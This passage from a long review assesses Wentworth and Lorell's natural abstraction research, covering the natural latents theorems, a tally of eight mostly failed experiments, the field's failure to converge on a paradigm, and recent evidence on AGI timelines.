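They also pointed out that the definitions depend on how someone divides up the system. If two particles are always on the same side of some point, each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so the system contains redundant information. That redundancy can disappear if someone instead describes the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Physicists use both descriptions, and switching between them changes nothing physical.

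Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred way to divide things up because causes act locally, so it makes no sense to define a variable that mixes five distant patches of space. One reviewer remained sceptical, since the centre of mass of many particles is such a variable and is reasonable to track. The reviewer has the better example, though Wentworth's answer may still work for most everyday objects.

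Nate Soares of MIRI published a harsher review the same month, after questioning Wentworth at length. He concentrated on a theorem about redundant information, which turned out to need infinitely many variables. Soares wanted to understand concepts such as "window", which cover only finitely many objects. He also found a case where the answer for the infinite system differed from the one that larger and larger finite systems approached.

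Soares also objected that the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem assumes that a small summary of the observations exists, when he thought the existence of such summaries was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and that he hadn't been paying enough attention to it.

Soares concluded that Wentworth had good intuitions but oversold his technical results. He considered a more charitable reading, that Wentworth had only meant the theorems to be suggestive, but Wentworth rejected that reading after seeing a draft. Soares was still enthusiastic about the research direction and thought someone could plausibly repair the theorem for finite systems.

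Wentworth agreed with Chan, Lang and Jenner that he needed finite approximations, and said he had been working on them for months. He defended his informal style by saying there is little point in perfecting a proof before finding the right definitions. That is a fair defence of sketches, but it doesn't fit well with "80% nailed down". When one of the reviewers suggested that most of the work on finite systems still lay ahead, Wentworth conceded that this work had been harder than he expected when he wrote most of the original posts.

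### Natural latents

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell had a definition of natural latents that works for finite systems and tolerates errors. A latent variable is a quantity, such as the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain observations but that is not directly observed. It is a natural latent over the parts of a system if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the parts are independent of one another once the latent is known. Redundancy means that the latent can still be recovered when any one part is missing.

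A deck of cards with one card missing gives an exact example. Suppose someone writes down the order of the cards, shuffles thoroughly, and writes down the new order. Anyone can tell from either list which card is missing, so the missing card satisfies redundancy. Once they know which card it is, the old order doesn't help them predict the new one, so the missing card also satisfies mediation. The Telephone Theorem gives the same answer, because shuffling destroys the information in the order but doesn't change which cards are in the deck.

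For parts X1 to Xn and a latent Λ, mediation is the equation

P(X1, …, Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × … × P(Xn | Λ).

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use a strict form of redundancy, in which each part on its own has to determine the latent:

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) = … = fn(Xn).

With only two parts, this is the same as the leave-one-out version, because leaving out one part leaves just the other.

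Most interesting cases are approximate. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand, and 1,000 flips produce 600 heads. The estimated chance of heads is 0.600. Leaving out one head changes the estimate to 599/999, or 0.5996, and leaving out one tail changes it to 600/999, or 0.6006. The ordinary sampling error with 1,000 flips is about 0.015, at least 25 times as large as either change, so no single flip matters much. Together, the flips provide about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the last flip adds less than 0.001 bits to the total from the others.

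The coin satisfies mediation exactly. Someone who doesn't know the bias should give the first flip a 50% chance of heads, but after seeing 600 heads in 999 flips, they should give the next one about 60%. Someone who already knows the chance is 60% learns nothing about the next flip from the others.

The strict form of redundancy fails badly here, though, because a single flip reveals very little about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell discuss the same difficulty for 1,000 rolls of a die, where their bound on the error also grows with the number of parts. They solve it by treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other, since each half gives a good estimate of the bias by itself. A finite number of rolls still can't reveal the bias exactly, so in practice the shared quantity is a rounded version of it.

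Many systems have no useful natural latent. The heights of two siblings are correlated because of shared genes and upbringing, but nobody can work out those shared causes from one sibling's height. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. They expect temperature to meet this demanding condition approximately in a gas at equilibrium, since any reasonably large chunk gives nearly the same reading. Whether "apple" or "justice" comes close is an empirical question.

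### Translating between two minds

The main theorem of the 2025 paper depends on a simpler result, that any mediator between two parts of a system determines any quantity that is redundant across them. A mediator is a variable that makes the two parts independent once its value is fixed, and a quantity is redundant if it can be read off either part alone. Once the mediator is fixed, the readings from the two parts are independent, but they also always agree. Independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so fixing the mediator also fixes the quantity.

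Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who have different models of the same world. They assume Alice and Bob divide some part of the world into the same two pieces and give the same probability to every combination of observations of those pieces. They also assume each model has a latent that mediates between the pieces. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so someone with full knowledge of Bob's latent could work out Alice's, whatever Bob's concepts are like.

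Without further assumptions, Alice has no other way to get this guarantee. Either piece of the world trivially mediates between itself and the other, so Bob might use a complete description of either one as his latent. Each piece on its own must therefore determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition. If both reasoners use natural latents, each can work out the other's, so the two latents contain the same information.

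For two pieces, the theorem implies that Bob's latent determines Alice's with an error of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

The paper includes a worked example of this bound. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is almost redundant, because both batches usually give the same one. They are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers about 6% of the possible values. Averaged over all biases, someone who sees one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the majority in the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, the bias determines the majority result to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation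 halves this bound.

This is an advance on the mathematics Soares reviewed. The theorem holds for two finite pieces of the world, with an explicit error bound, and the paper contains complete proofs. The proofs don't use resampling, so the earlier mistake doesn't affect them.

The assumptions are still far from the situation of a person trying to understand an AI. Wentworth and Lorell assume exact agreement on probabilities, but an AI that predicts forests better than people do doesn't give the same probabilities as they do. People would have to find parts of the world where the two sets of predictions match. The paper also takes the division into pieces as given, so the objection about the two particles remains. The latents belong to a probabilistic model, so an engineer with a neural network would first have to find out what plays the same role in it.

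Even if all the assumptions hold, the translation might be impossible to carry out. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this problem in 2023 with an example from cryptography. Some functions scramble a message in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so the scrambled version contains all the information in the original but nobody can read it. Similarly, Bob's latent could determine Alice's without there being any practical way to work hers out from his. Wentworth had agreed that the theory needed to deal with how minds represent information, but the 2025 theorem doesn't do so.

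### Extensions and work by others

In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell worked out a version of natural latents for Solomonoff inductors, something Wentworth had wanted for years. These inductors are idealised reasoners that consider every computer program that could have produced their observations and give more weight to shorter programs. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, they credit this version with helping to identify particular clusters of similar things, which is relevant to words like "tree". They also use natural latents to split a large summary into components, such as the separate wires and transistors of a circuit, though they say this works only "to some extent". The splitting begins to answer the complaint that the theory treated all redundant information as one lump. No computer can run a true Solomonoff inductor, so the result is far from a practical tool.

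The 2025 paper gives only an informal argument that minds will learn natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system with limited internal capacity has a reason to use it when predicting one part of the world from another. It is also the largest redundant quantity, so a system that can't rely on any single input has a reason to track it. Both reasons are plausible, but a proof would have to account for how the system learns. One reader of the 2023 review had already asked for such an account, including how many examples and how much computation a learner would need.

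Other researchers have found that natural abstractions can depend on the mind using them. *Natural Abstraction: Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* uses a different mathematical definition and includes examples where strong natural abstractions exist and others where they don't. In some cases, they exist only at certain levels of capability, and the best abstractions for minds of different sizes can have nothing in common. If real environments behave like that, a much more capable AI might drop the concepts people use.

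The Shallow Review lists further theoretical work, including Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation* and a paper on causality between levels of abstraction by Scott Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Lang and others. The causality paper supports Wentworth's 2022 claim that other theorists were interested in this problem, but it is weaker evidence that they were converging on his answer.

### What was still missing at the end of 2025

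At the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell described natural latents as a "major foothold" and the first core mathematical piece of a future theory. Most of the gaps they listed exist because natural latents only identify which information matters, while a usable theory has to do more with that information.

The theory's clearest limitation is that it doesn't specify how information is represented. It can identify the temperature of a gas as the information that distant parts of the gas share, but it doesn't distinguish between a temperature stored as a plain number and the same number encrypted. An interpretability researcher needs to know which format to look for.

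Natural latents don't provide high-level laws. They might establish that pressure, volume and temperature are the right variables for a gas, but they don't give the equation that relates them or an efficient way to derive it from the behaviour of the molecules.

The researchers also can't efficiently generate the details from the summary. Suppose someone knows the temperature and wants to generate a realistic arrangement of molecules in a small region. The molecules just outside the region affect those inside it, so the person first needs a realistic arrangement for the boundary, which nobody knows how to generate efficiently either. Controlling for the long-range information doesn't remove this problem.

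Their question about why box-and-line diagrams suit so many technical subjects is more speculative. One reader suggested that people draw such diagrams only for things they can follow. A molecular simulation can reproduce methanol's freezing point of −98°C, but nobody draws a diagram of why it isn't −96°C, because the diagram would need too many arrows. On this view, the diagrams may reflect the limits of human minds more than the structure of the world, which would be a problem for the hypothesis.

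For neural networks, Wentworth and Lorell still regard singular learning theory, or something like it, as a probable foundation. Another reader objected that its standard version describes a learner that compares every possible setting of the network, whereas real training makes small local improvements. Local training will practically never find a solution with 1,000 parts that are useless until they are all in place, but it has a far better chance if the network can learn the parts in useful chunks of 50. The reader hadn't worked this out rigorously, but a theory of what networks learn has to account for which solutions training can find.

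A third reader doubted that natural latents were much progress. He thought the researchers had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, and had lumped particular objects, such as one tree, together with categories, such as trees in general. He admitted that he hadn't followed the work closely since mid-2024. His complaint raises a fair doubt about how much of human thought the definition covers, though it doesn't affect the proofs.

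### How the three-year estimate turned out

Wentworth's estimate covered the core concepts of agent foundations, which include agents and their goals as well as abstraction. In 2022, he thought everything else in agent foundations became much easier once he had a workable definition of abstraction. At the end of 2024, he reported that a model of agents had resolved his most pressing confusions about what kind of thing human values are. Judged by his own understanding, he could reasonably claim to have delivered a good part of what he expected, but nobody else can check that understanding, and he had misjudged his progress before.

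The forecast was partly met, judged by what was proved. Wentworth and Lorell had developed natural latents by the end of 2023, a year before the deadline, and the definition fixed the most serious technical fault the reviewers found. The complete paper followed in September 2025. The Telephone Theorem doesn't count, because Wentworth already had it when he made the forecast.

The forecast failed by the standard of a finished core theory, and Wentworth's earlier figure of 80% had been far too high. A year after the deadline, the researchers had only the theory's first piece and were looking for the next. They had no theorem that different minds will learn the same concepts, and no account of how those minds would represent them.

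## What the experiments and prototypes delivered

Wentworth expected the project to produce software as well as theorems. When he announced it in April 2021, he planned to write programs that compute the abstractions in a simulated world, and by that December he expected to have efficient ones in the first half of 2022. Between 2021 and 2025, he and his collaborators tried at least eight times to apply the theory. The first attempt clearly succeeded on an artificial system, but none of the others led to a tool that the researchers have released.

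### A network where the idea worked

Nine days after the announcement, Wentworth published *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), which tested whether a short summary of one part of a system can hold all the information about it that is relevant to distant parts. He simulated a network of 50,000 variables spread over a plane. Each variable was a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus random noise. The small chunks of a solid object behave in much the same way, pushing on each other while heat jostles them.

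Wentworth picked two distant patches, of 109 and 129 variables, and calculated how strongly each variable in one varied with each variable in the other. He then used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to separate these links into channels, ordered from strongest to weakest. The strengths were about 600,000, 122, 0.19 and 0.001, and the rest were smaller. He thought everything from about 0.001 down was probably rounding error. If so, three numbers are enough to summarize all the information one patch contains about the other. He estimated that at most seven would be needed.

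When he replaced the second patch with a third, about three numbers were again enough. Two of them were nearly the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. The hypothesis predicts this, because observers in different places should need roughly the same summary.

He also tested whether the summary was little more than a list of the variables on the patch's edge, since all influence has to pass through them. Enlarging the patch added variables to its edge but didn't lengthen the summary. He then connected the variables at random, a less favourable layout because almost no two variables are far apart. The summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers, and those from different patches matched only some of the time.

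The result is solid but less surprising than it looks, because when an influence passes through many linear steps, a few combinations of variables usually end up far stronger than the rest, whatever the individual weights are. The network also contained nothing that people have a word for, and Wentworth didn't train an AI on it, so he tested only the first of the project's three claims. One reader pointed out that living things and machines actively hold some quantities steady, which a random network doesn't do. Many everyday concepts, such as "dog" or "fridge", refer to living things or machines.

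### The program that was nearly ready

Wentworth planned to extend the method to more complicated systems by treating each small region as linear, and he hoped to learn quickly from computer experiments. In the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported that the plan "ran straight into a brick wall".

The problem was chaos, the rapid growth of small errors that makes the gas in a box unpredictable. A program has to work out which information chaos destroys and which survives. Wentworth had hoped to do this by measuring how quickly nearby paths separate within one small region. But the paths of a chaotic system wander far away and later return very close to where they started, which measurements within a small region can't detect. The method therefore couldn't handle even his standard example.

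He went back to theory, which he described as "glacially slow", and came up with the Telephone Theorem. For a programmer, the theorem replaces an enormous calculation over everything unknown with a search for two functions that always agree, which is still hard but much easier. By September he felt "very close" to the first big milestone, a program that takes a detailed simulation and returns the natural abstractions in it. He had a conjectured formula and some rough arguments for it, and he hoped to test it soon on reasonably large simulations.

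In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, he wrote that the algorithms "basically didn't happen". This was partly because he had accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of 2022, which he regretted, and had spent a lot of time training new researchers and writing introductory material.

But he also still lacked the theory, because the algorithms he meant to implement next relied on his mistaken maximum-entropy proof. He had probably felt close because he needed only a proof before he could write the code, but the proof was the hard part. The later yearly plans include no report of a working program of this kind, though by the end of 2025 more than four years had passed since he felt he was nearly there.

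### The Game of Life and the digit network

Wentworth mentioned two other experiments in the 2022 update, neither of which he had written up. One used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. People who study it have already named its recurring patterns, such as the glider, a small shape that moves diagonally across the grid. This makes it a good test for an abstraction tool, because a working tool should pick out gliders from the raw cells.

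Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade both tried to calculate the game's natural abstractions, but it "basically did not work". A reader asked which abstractions they had looked for and how the calculations had failed, but the comment thread contains no answer. Their approximations may have been too crude, which would hardly matter for the hypothesis, or the definition itself may not pick out gliders, which would count heavily against it.

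The other experiment used a small network that generates images. Wentworth reported that he had calculated "local" natural abstractions in it and that this "worked quite well". In a separate comment thread, he gave more detail about what seems to be the same experiment. The network turns a short list of numbers into a picture, and he calculated how each part of the picture would change if he nudged the numbers slightly. Under a rough, local version of the hypothesis, distant parts of the picture should depend on the same few combinations of inputs and otherwise vary independently, and he found that they basically did. He also got two separately trained networks to produce nearly the same picture, and found that roughly the same small changes to it were possible in both.

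Wentworth called this "rough heuristic testing" and said he hadn't carefully derived the predictions from the theory. The two networks would also be expected to agree if both had just learned the same collection of pictures. The reader he was talking to noted that two networks can behave alike on their training data and still be very different inside, and that such local methods can't tell them apart. The internals are what matter for alignment, because retargeting the search depends on them.

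An earlier attempt by Wentworth to match features between networks had gone worse. He used a simple network that labels pictures of handwritten digits. A few images that the network got wrong, or only just got right, dominated the results, and the effect he was looking for did not matter much.

### The image editor

By late 2023, natural latents had removed what Wentworth saw as the biggest theoretical obstacle, and he and Lorell tried to go straight to a product, an image editor built on a standard image generator. A user would change the natural latents inside the network, and the picture would change to match. Similar editors already existed, but the researchers hoped natural latents would fit human concepts better, so that editing would feel like directly changing the things in the picture.

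The researchers called their approach a "speedrun". Turning a correct theory into a working method normally takes many rounds of trial and error, and they tried to skip most of these by choosing the easiest, hackiest option at each step. They thought it probably wouldn't work but expected to learn something useful anyway.

After three to four months, the editor "did not work very well", and Wentworth and Lorell had learned little from it. At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that they now considered the project "a pretty major mistake". If both worked on it full time, it took six to eight months of labour. That is a lot for a programme with two main researchers, and far more than the few days or couple of weeks that Wentworth had given in 2022 as the usual length of a computational experiment.

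A reader then asked how this failure fitted with the image network that had worked "quite well" in 2022. Wentworth replied that the earlier network was "a little MNIST net" (MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits) and that the two attempts had been about equally successful, but that he and Lorell had used a much stricter standard the second time. In 2022 it was enough to move anything in the picture in any natural way, whereas in the later attempt they wanted to do things like move one person's head.

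The higher standard is reasonable, because nobody would buy an editor that moves things unpredictably. But about the same degree of success therefore counted as a good result in 2022 and a failure in 2024, and Wentworth hadn't published either standard before he ran the experiment. Someone who read only the 2022 update would have recorded a success in a neural network and might have concluded that the theory was starting to work in practice. If the editor did about as well as the digit network, it presumably changed some pictures in natural ways, though the researchers haven't shown any examples.

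### Why the failure taught them so little

For a user to move one person's head in a picture, the head's position has to be a natural latent of the picture, and the network has to represent it somewhere. The researchers' method then has to find that representation, and changing it has to move the head without wrecking the rest of the picture. Wentworth and Lorell took shortcuts throughout, and any of them could have caused the bad edits. The bad edits were therefore almost no evidence about whether natural latents are the right idea.

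The test could therefore have provided strong evidence for the theory but little against it. A good editor is hard to build by accident, and the researchers expected a bad one whether the theory was right or wrong.

Researchers also lacked a settled way to test the theory inside a neural network. In a comment thread about natural latents, Wentworth wrote that they would typically find some signal inside a network by any method, then check whether it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. A reader asked how to check this in a large model such as Meta's Llama, where researchers could run statistical tests on many samples or analyse the network's machinery directly. Wentworth replied that this was a big open question that they were still figuring out.

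Even a signal that passes both checks might not be the one a user wants. Another reader gave the example of a collection of dogs. "Dog" is a natural latent over the whole collection, but the three-legged grey dogs share some further information, as do the members of every other subset. The theory doesn't predict which of these a network will learn.

A more informative test would have started with a system for which the right answer was already known. Wentworth had planned this in 2021, as the convergence test in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. One reader suggested a version that needs few resources and uses the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours. Physicists know which summaries of the grid matter. A network would learn to output a few variables that make the magnets as independent of each other as possible, with a penalty for including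 too much information. Researchers could then compare these variables with those that physicists use and those that other networks find.

Before starting on the image editor, the researchers could have written down a list of edits and a pass mark. They could also have measured each variable's mediation and redundancy errors before looking at any pictures, which would have distinguished failing to find a natural latent from finding one that was useless for editing. They would also have needed a rival method for comparison and a network with random weights as a control. The control matters because researchers have found that some standard scores for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features inside networks, are about the same for trained language models as for models with random weights.

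Finally, Wentworth and Lorell could have said which result would make them change the theory. A two-week version of the Ising test would have taught them more than a four-month editor that fails for unknown reasons, even though all these steps would have slowed the project. They might say that slowing down defeats the point of a speedrun.

Using image models made the problem worse. Wentworth thinks the field's focus on language models is a mistake, because he cares about patterns in the physical world, and pixels are closer to that world than words are. Several readers disagreed. One said images are messy, while text is clean and already maps onto concepts people understand.

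Both sides have a point about feedback. With a language model, a researcher can compare an internal variable with ready-made words, but a match is weaker evidence because people already did the abstracting when they chose those words. A match in an image model would be stronger evidence, but there is less to match against. Another commenter noticed far more structure in generated images than he had names for. Wentworth and Lorell chose the harder test, which made it even more important to decide in advance what would count as passing.

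### Fluids and a second image project

In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks trying to apply natural latents to fluid mechanics. Simulating a fluid in full detail takes too much computation, so engineers choose summary quantities by hand and write separate code for the large and small scales. They hoped to use natural latents to find the right summaries automatically. Wentworth thought this could make every existing fluid simulator obsolete. By the end of the year, the work had "not yet yielded anything notable".

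Fluids would be a better test than an image editor. Engineers already know many of the summaries a successful method should find, and anyone can compare two simulators for speed and accuracy, whereas testing an image editor means judging whether its edits feel natural. But turbulent fluids are chaotic, so the researchers faced a version of the problem that had stopped Wentworth in 2021. He hasn't said how far they got or whether chaos was the obstacle.

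At the end of 2024, Wentworth and Lorell were working on another project with an image generator and said they might write more about it later. They don't mention its outcome in the 2025 update to *The Plan*, and no public write-up seems to exist. By then they were looking for the next piece of theory. They mention that commutative diagrams, which show different routes through a calculation that lead to the same answer, have some "surprising approximate solutions" in neural networks, but they give no experiment or numbers.

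The researchers stopped reporting on the second image project, but that alone doesn't mean it failed. They may have made it part of other work or still be using it. However, if it had produced the kind of editor they wanted in 2023, they would have had good reason to say so.

### Was the theory losing touch with reality?

In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth reported that theory was going considerably faster than expected and practice mildly slower. He said this could be a warning sign that theory was "coming decoupled from reality", but the difference was small enough that he wasn't too worried yet.

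Two years later, the reader who had asked about the earlier image network quoted this warning back to Wentworth. The reader worried that getting good results for deep learning would be most of the difficulty, and that more theory in other settings would make little progress on it. Wentworth replied that the difficulty of crossing the gap had been "pretty on-par" with his expectations since 2022.

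That may well be true. He had privately allowed five years for the practical work and expected the speedrun to fail. But he never published what he expected to have working after two or three years, so nobody else can check his answer. Even if he correctly predicted how hard the work would be, the theory might still not fit real networks.

Wentworth said he was more worried that findings about today's networks won't apply to tomorrow's. If a future AI works like a society of language models talking to each other, the link between any piece of text and what the system does in the world would be very different, and careful work on a single model might be useless. This is a good reason to want a general theory. But a theory that covers all sorts of minds should also cover today's networks, so they are a fair place to test it.

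Since 2022, the researchers have published a sound theorem with an error bound, but no experiment that measures the error in a trained network. Without that measurement, nobody knows whether the theorem is useful for understanding a real AI.

### Tests by other researchers

Published tests of natural latents in trained networks are hard to find, even from other groups and even in 2025 and 2026. Most of the work that the Shallow Review lists under natural abstractions is theoretical. The list includes *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who argue that different networks are coming to represent the world in similar ways. This is close to the convergence claim, but similar representations needn't satisfy mediation or redundancy.

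The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *the world inside neural networks* that language models' internal representations reflect the structure of the things they represent, such as numbers, days of the week and months of the year. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the structure seems to come from the world. But the models learned from text by people who already think of the months as a cycle, so they could have picked up the human concept. To support the hypothesis, the same structure would have to appear in a system that learned without human descriptions.

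Goodfire has also built something close to the product that Wentworth and Lorell wanted. Its *painting with concepts* demonstrates an editor in which users paint a model's internal features onto an image, for example "animal opening its mouth" onto a dragon. Other researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features inside an image generator, in work presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They edited pictures by switching those features on and off, and built a benchmark to measure how well this works.

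So people managed to edit images through a network's internals without the theory of natural latents. This doesn't refute the theory, because natural latents might still give cleaner edits or carry over better from one network to the next. But Wentworth and Lorell would now have to show that their variables work better than features that others can find with a general-purpose tool.

### What unpublished results do to the count

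The table lists every attempt described here by Wentworth and his collaborators.

| Attempt | Time spent | Reported result | Published detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network, 2021 | Not stated | Worked | Method, numbers and limits |
| Extension to chaotic systems, 2021 | Part of six months | Failed | An explanation of why |
| Digit classifier | Not stated | Failed | A short comment |
| Game of Life, 2022 | Not stated | Failed | One sentence |
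| Digit generator, 2022 | Not stated | "Quite well", later put on a par with the image editor | A short comment |
| Image editor, 2023–24 | 3–4 months | Failed | The aim and general approach |
| Fluid mechanics, 2024 | Several weeks | Nothing notable | The aim |
| Second image-generator project, 2024 | Not stated | Unknown | None |

Of the eight attempts found in experiment write-ups, yearly plans and comment threads, one clearly succeeded, one produced a result that Wentworth later marked down, five failed or produced nothing notable, and one has no known outcome. The clear success is also the only attempt with a full method and numbers, so someone who counts only the experiment write-ups will find one success out of one. The count of eight is incomplete, because Wentworth mentioned in 2024 that there had also been "a bunch of small investigations" with nothing to show for them.

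Outsiders know about most of the failures only because Wentworth, to his credit, volunteered them. But a failure reported in one sentence is nearly useless as evidence. Without knowing whether the method or the definition was at fault, critics can't fairly count the Game of Life failure against the hypothesis, and supporters can't explain it away. The digit generator was a success, but nobody can reproduce it, so it shouldn't raise anyone's confidence much.

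One reviewer of the September 2021 update advised most people to wait for the project's final report, "be it positive or negative". Wentworth has instead spread the results over yearly plans and replies to comments. Anyone trying the Game of Life again today would have to start from scratch and could not tell whether they were repeating the same mistake.

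## How alignment research and AI developed against the forecasts

Wentworth's forecasts about proofs and prototypes depended mainly on him and Lorell, but two others depended on people he didn't control. He expected alignment research to gain a paradigm by about December 2026, and he expected AGI to take long enough for the work to be finished first. The field has not converged as he hoped. His estimated date for AGI is still years away, but AI has developed in ways that make his slower scenario harder to defend.

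### Why a paradigm looked close in 2022

In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth based his 40% forecast of convergence on the overlap he saw among theorists and on the rapid growth of interpretability, where Chris Olah's lab had long led but was no longer far ahead of everyone else. He thought the paradigm was coming together a little faster than he had expected.

The subject grew, but Wentworth noted that many of its researchers hadn't accepted what he saw as the central point, that they needed a mathematical account of the structures in the world that a network represents. Suppose a researcher finds a signal in a network that becomes active for pictures of dogs and labels it "dog". Wentworth thinks such a label is nearly useless until someone can say precisely what in the world it refers to.

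He expected interpretability researchers to adopt his view fairly quickly, because their experiments gave them strong feedback. This was probably the weakest step in the forecast, since good feedback can make people better at what they are already doing without changing their minds about what to do. For example, an experiment can show that strengthening the "dog" signal puts more dogs in the output, and a researcher can use that result without any theory of what a dog is.

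In the comments on the update, Wentworth wrote that people often fail because they make plans for a "we" that will never follow them. He thought a sound plan relies only on actions the planner can take alone and things other people would do anyway. He could publicise the convergence, write papers that might attract other theorists, and train newcomers. He thought his version of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, saved participants at least three years of working through the same few bad ideas.

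### Why Wentworth gave up on it

By December 2024, Wentworth had "largely given up on that hope", and he explained why in *The Field of AI Alignment*, published that month. He compared the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He argued that most alignment researchers choose problems that are easy to make progress on instead of the ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

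His main explanation is a selection effect. In his example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a project. Alice looks for a way to make an AI reveal what it knows even when its sensors give people a false picture. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. After enough rounds of this, most of the field is made up of researchers like Bob, whether or not debate matters. AI companies add another bias, because a chief executive who wants to race will favour the safety expert whose views seem to permit it.

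Wentworth also thinks that when newcomers glimpse the hard version of a problem and see no way to start, they go back to something easier without quite noticing. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, instead of relying on student clubs as it does now. In 2022, training people was one of his few ways to influence the field, but he no longer thinks it can replace years of technical study.

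The selection argument is plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to be foolish. But as Wentworth admits, the same pattern would appear whether or not the easy problems were the right ones. He assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, linking to earlier arguments, and doesn't count researchers. One reviewer wrote that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for tractable problems. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, found blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly and defended research on sparse autoencoders and debate.

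Wentworth forecast that the field would converge on his problem, and his report that it didn't is more reliable than his explanation. He had good reason to want the forecast to come true, and these critics don't claim that it did. They dispute whether other people's work is worthless.

### Whether alignment has a paradigm in 2026

The 2022 forecast uses the narrowest definition, which requires most of the field to be working on decoding networks. This had not happened by the December 2024 deadline. Wentworth had expected a shift towards strategies that mostly don't rely on a reward signal, but hundreds of people were still working on iterative alignment when Arb Research later surveyed the field.

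He gave the forecast a 40% chance, so the miss is weak evidence about his judgement. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 40% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.16, where 0 is perfect and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

Under the broader 2021 definition, a shared roadmap and toolset, the forecast has until December 2026 to come true. In *The Plan*, Wentworth predicted that researchers would by then be able to measure whether a model knows what a tree is, whether it has a notion of human values, and whether "human" is a natural abstraction. He expected the answers to be quantities, from a standard method that would also work on new kinds of system. Researchers don't have such a method, and with less than three months left, the forecast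 will almost certainly fail by this definition.

Researchers also disagree about questions that a paradigm normally settles. In the comments on Wentworth's 2024 plan, one researcher reported that more interpretability techniques work on bigger language models. Another would have bet weakly that bigger models are harder to interpret, and a third thought the techniques work best in a middle range of sizes. One researcher wrote that the field was nowhere near checking whether an AI would kill people, and that researchers were still asking questions such as whether the complexity of a network made of independent circuits is the sum of the circuits' complexities. Wentworth replied that this was exactly the problem, because researchers were studying the inside of the network without connecting it to the world outside.

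If a paradigm is defined more loosely, as a community with shared tools and standards, the forecast has partly come true. Many interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders and have benchmarks to compare them. Wentworth allowed that there had been "some degree of paradigm formation", though around what he considers the wrong problems. That kind of paradigm doesn't justify his original optimism, which depended on faster progress on the hard problems.

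Wentworth's weaker forecast was only that he himself would find a paradigm workable. He and Lorell now have natural latents and a list of problems to solve next, more than he had in 2021. But at the end of 2025 they described their main focus as "wide open, very exploratory", and they still lack most of the tools to answer the many questions they have identified. Unless that changes by December, this forecast looks likely to fail too.

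### AGI forecasts that aren't due yet

It is too early to grade most of Wentworth's AI forecasts. The window for his 2021 median begins in December 2031. His 2022 forecast gave a 20–30% chance of AGI by around December 2027. The faster of his two 2024 cases, in which AI reaches criticality, also runs until around then. He thought any good outcome in that case would probably require people to hand much of alignment research to AI.

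METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5 was released in August 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-5's at 214 minutes, less than half of that.

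Models reached the eight-hour horizon about six months later. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks are mostly programming problems with a clear test of success, so a long horizon doesn't show that a model can run a research programme.

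The AI companies' own reports are more direct evidence about self-improvement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities.

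Other evidence suggests that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise has been fairly steady so far. If AI were speeding up its own development, the rise should be getting steeper, unless each further gain is also getting harder.

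Opinion on AGI timelines has been less steady than AI progress. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a burst of short timelines after o1 and o3, scepticism in 2025, and then sudden predictions in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent. Its summary is that AI has been getting a bit more useful every month for years.

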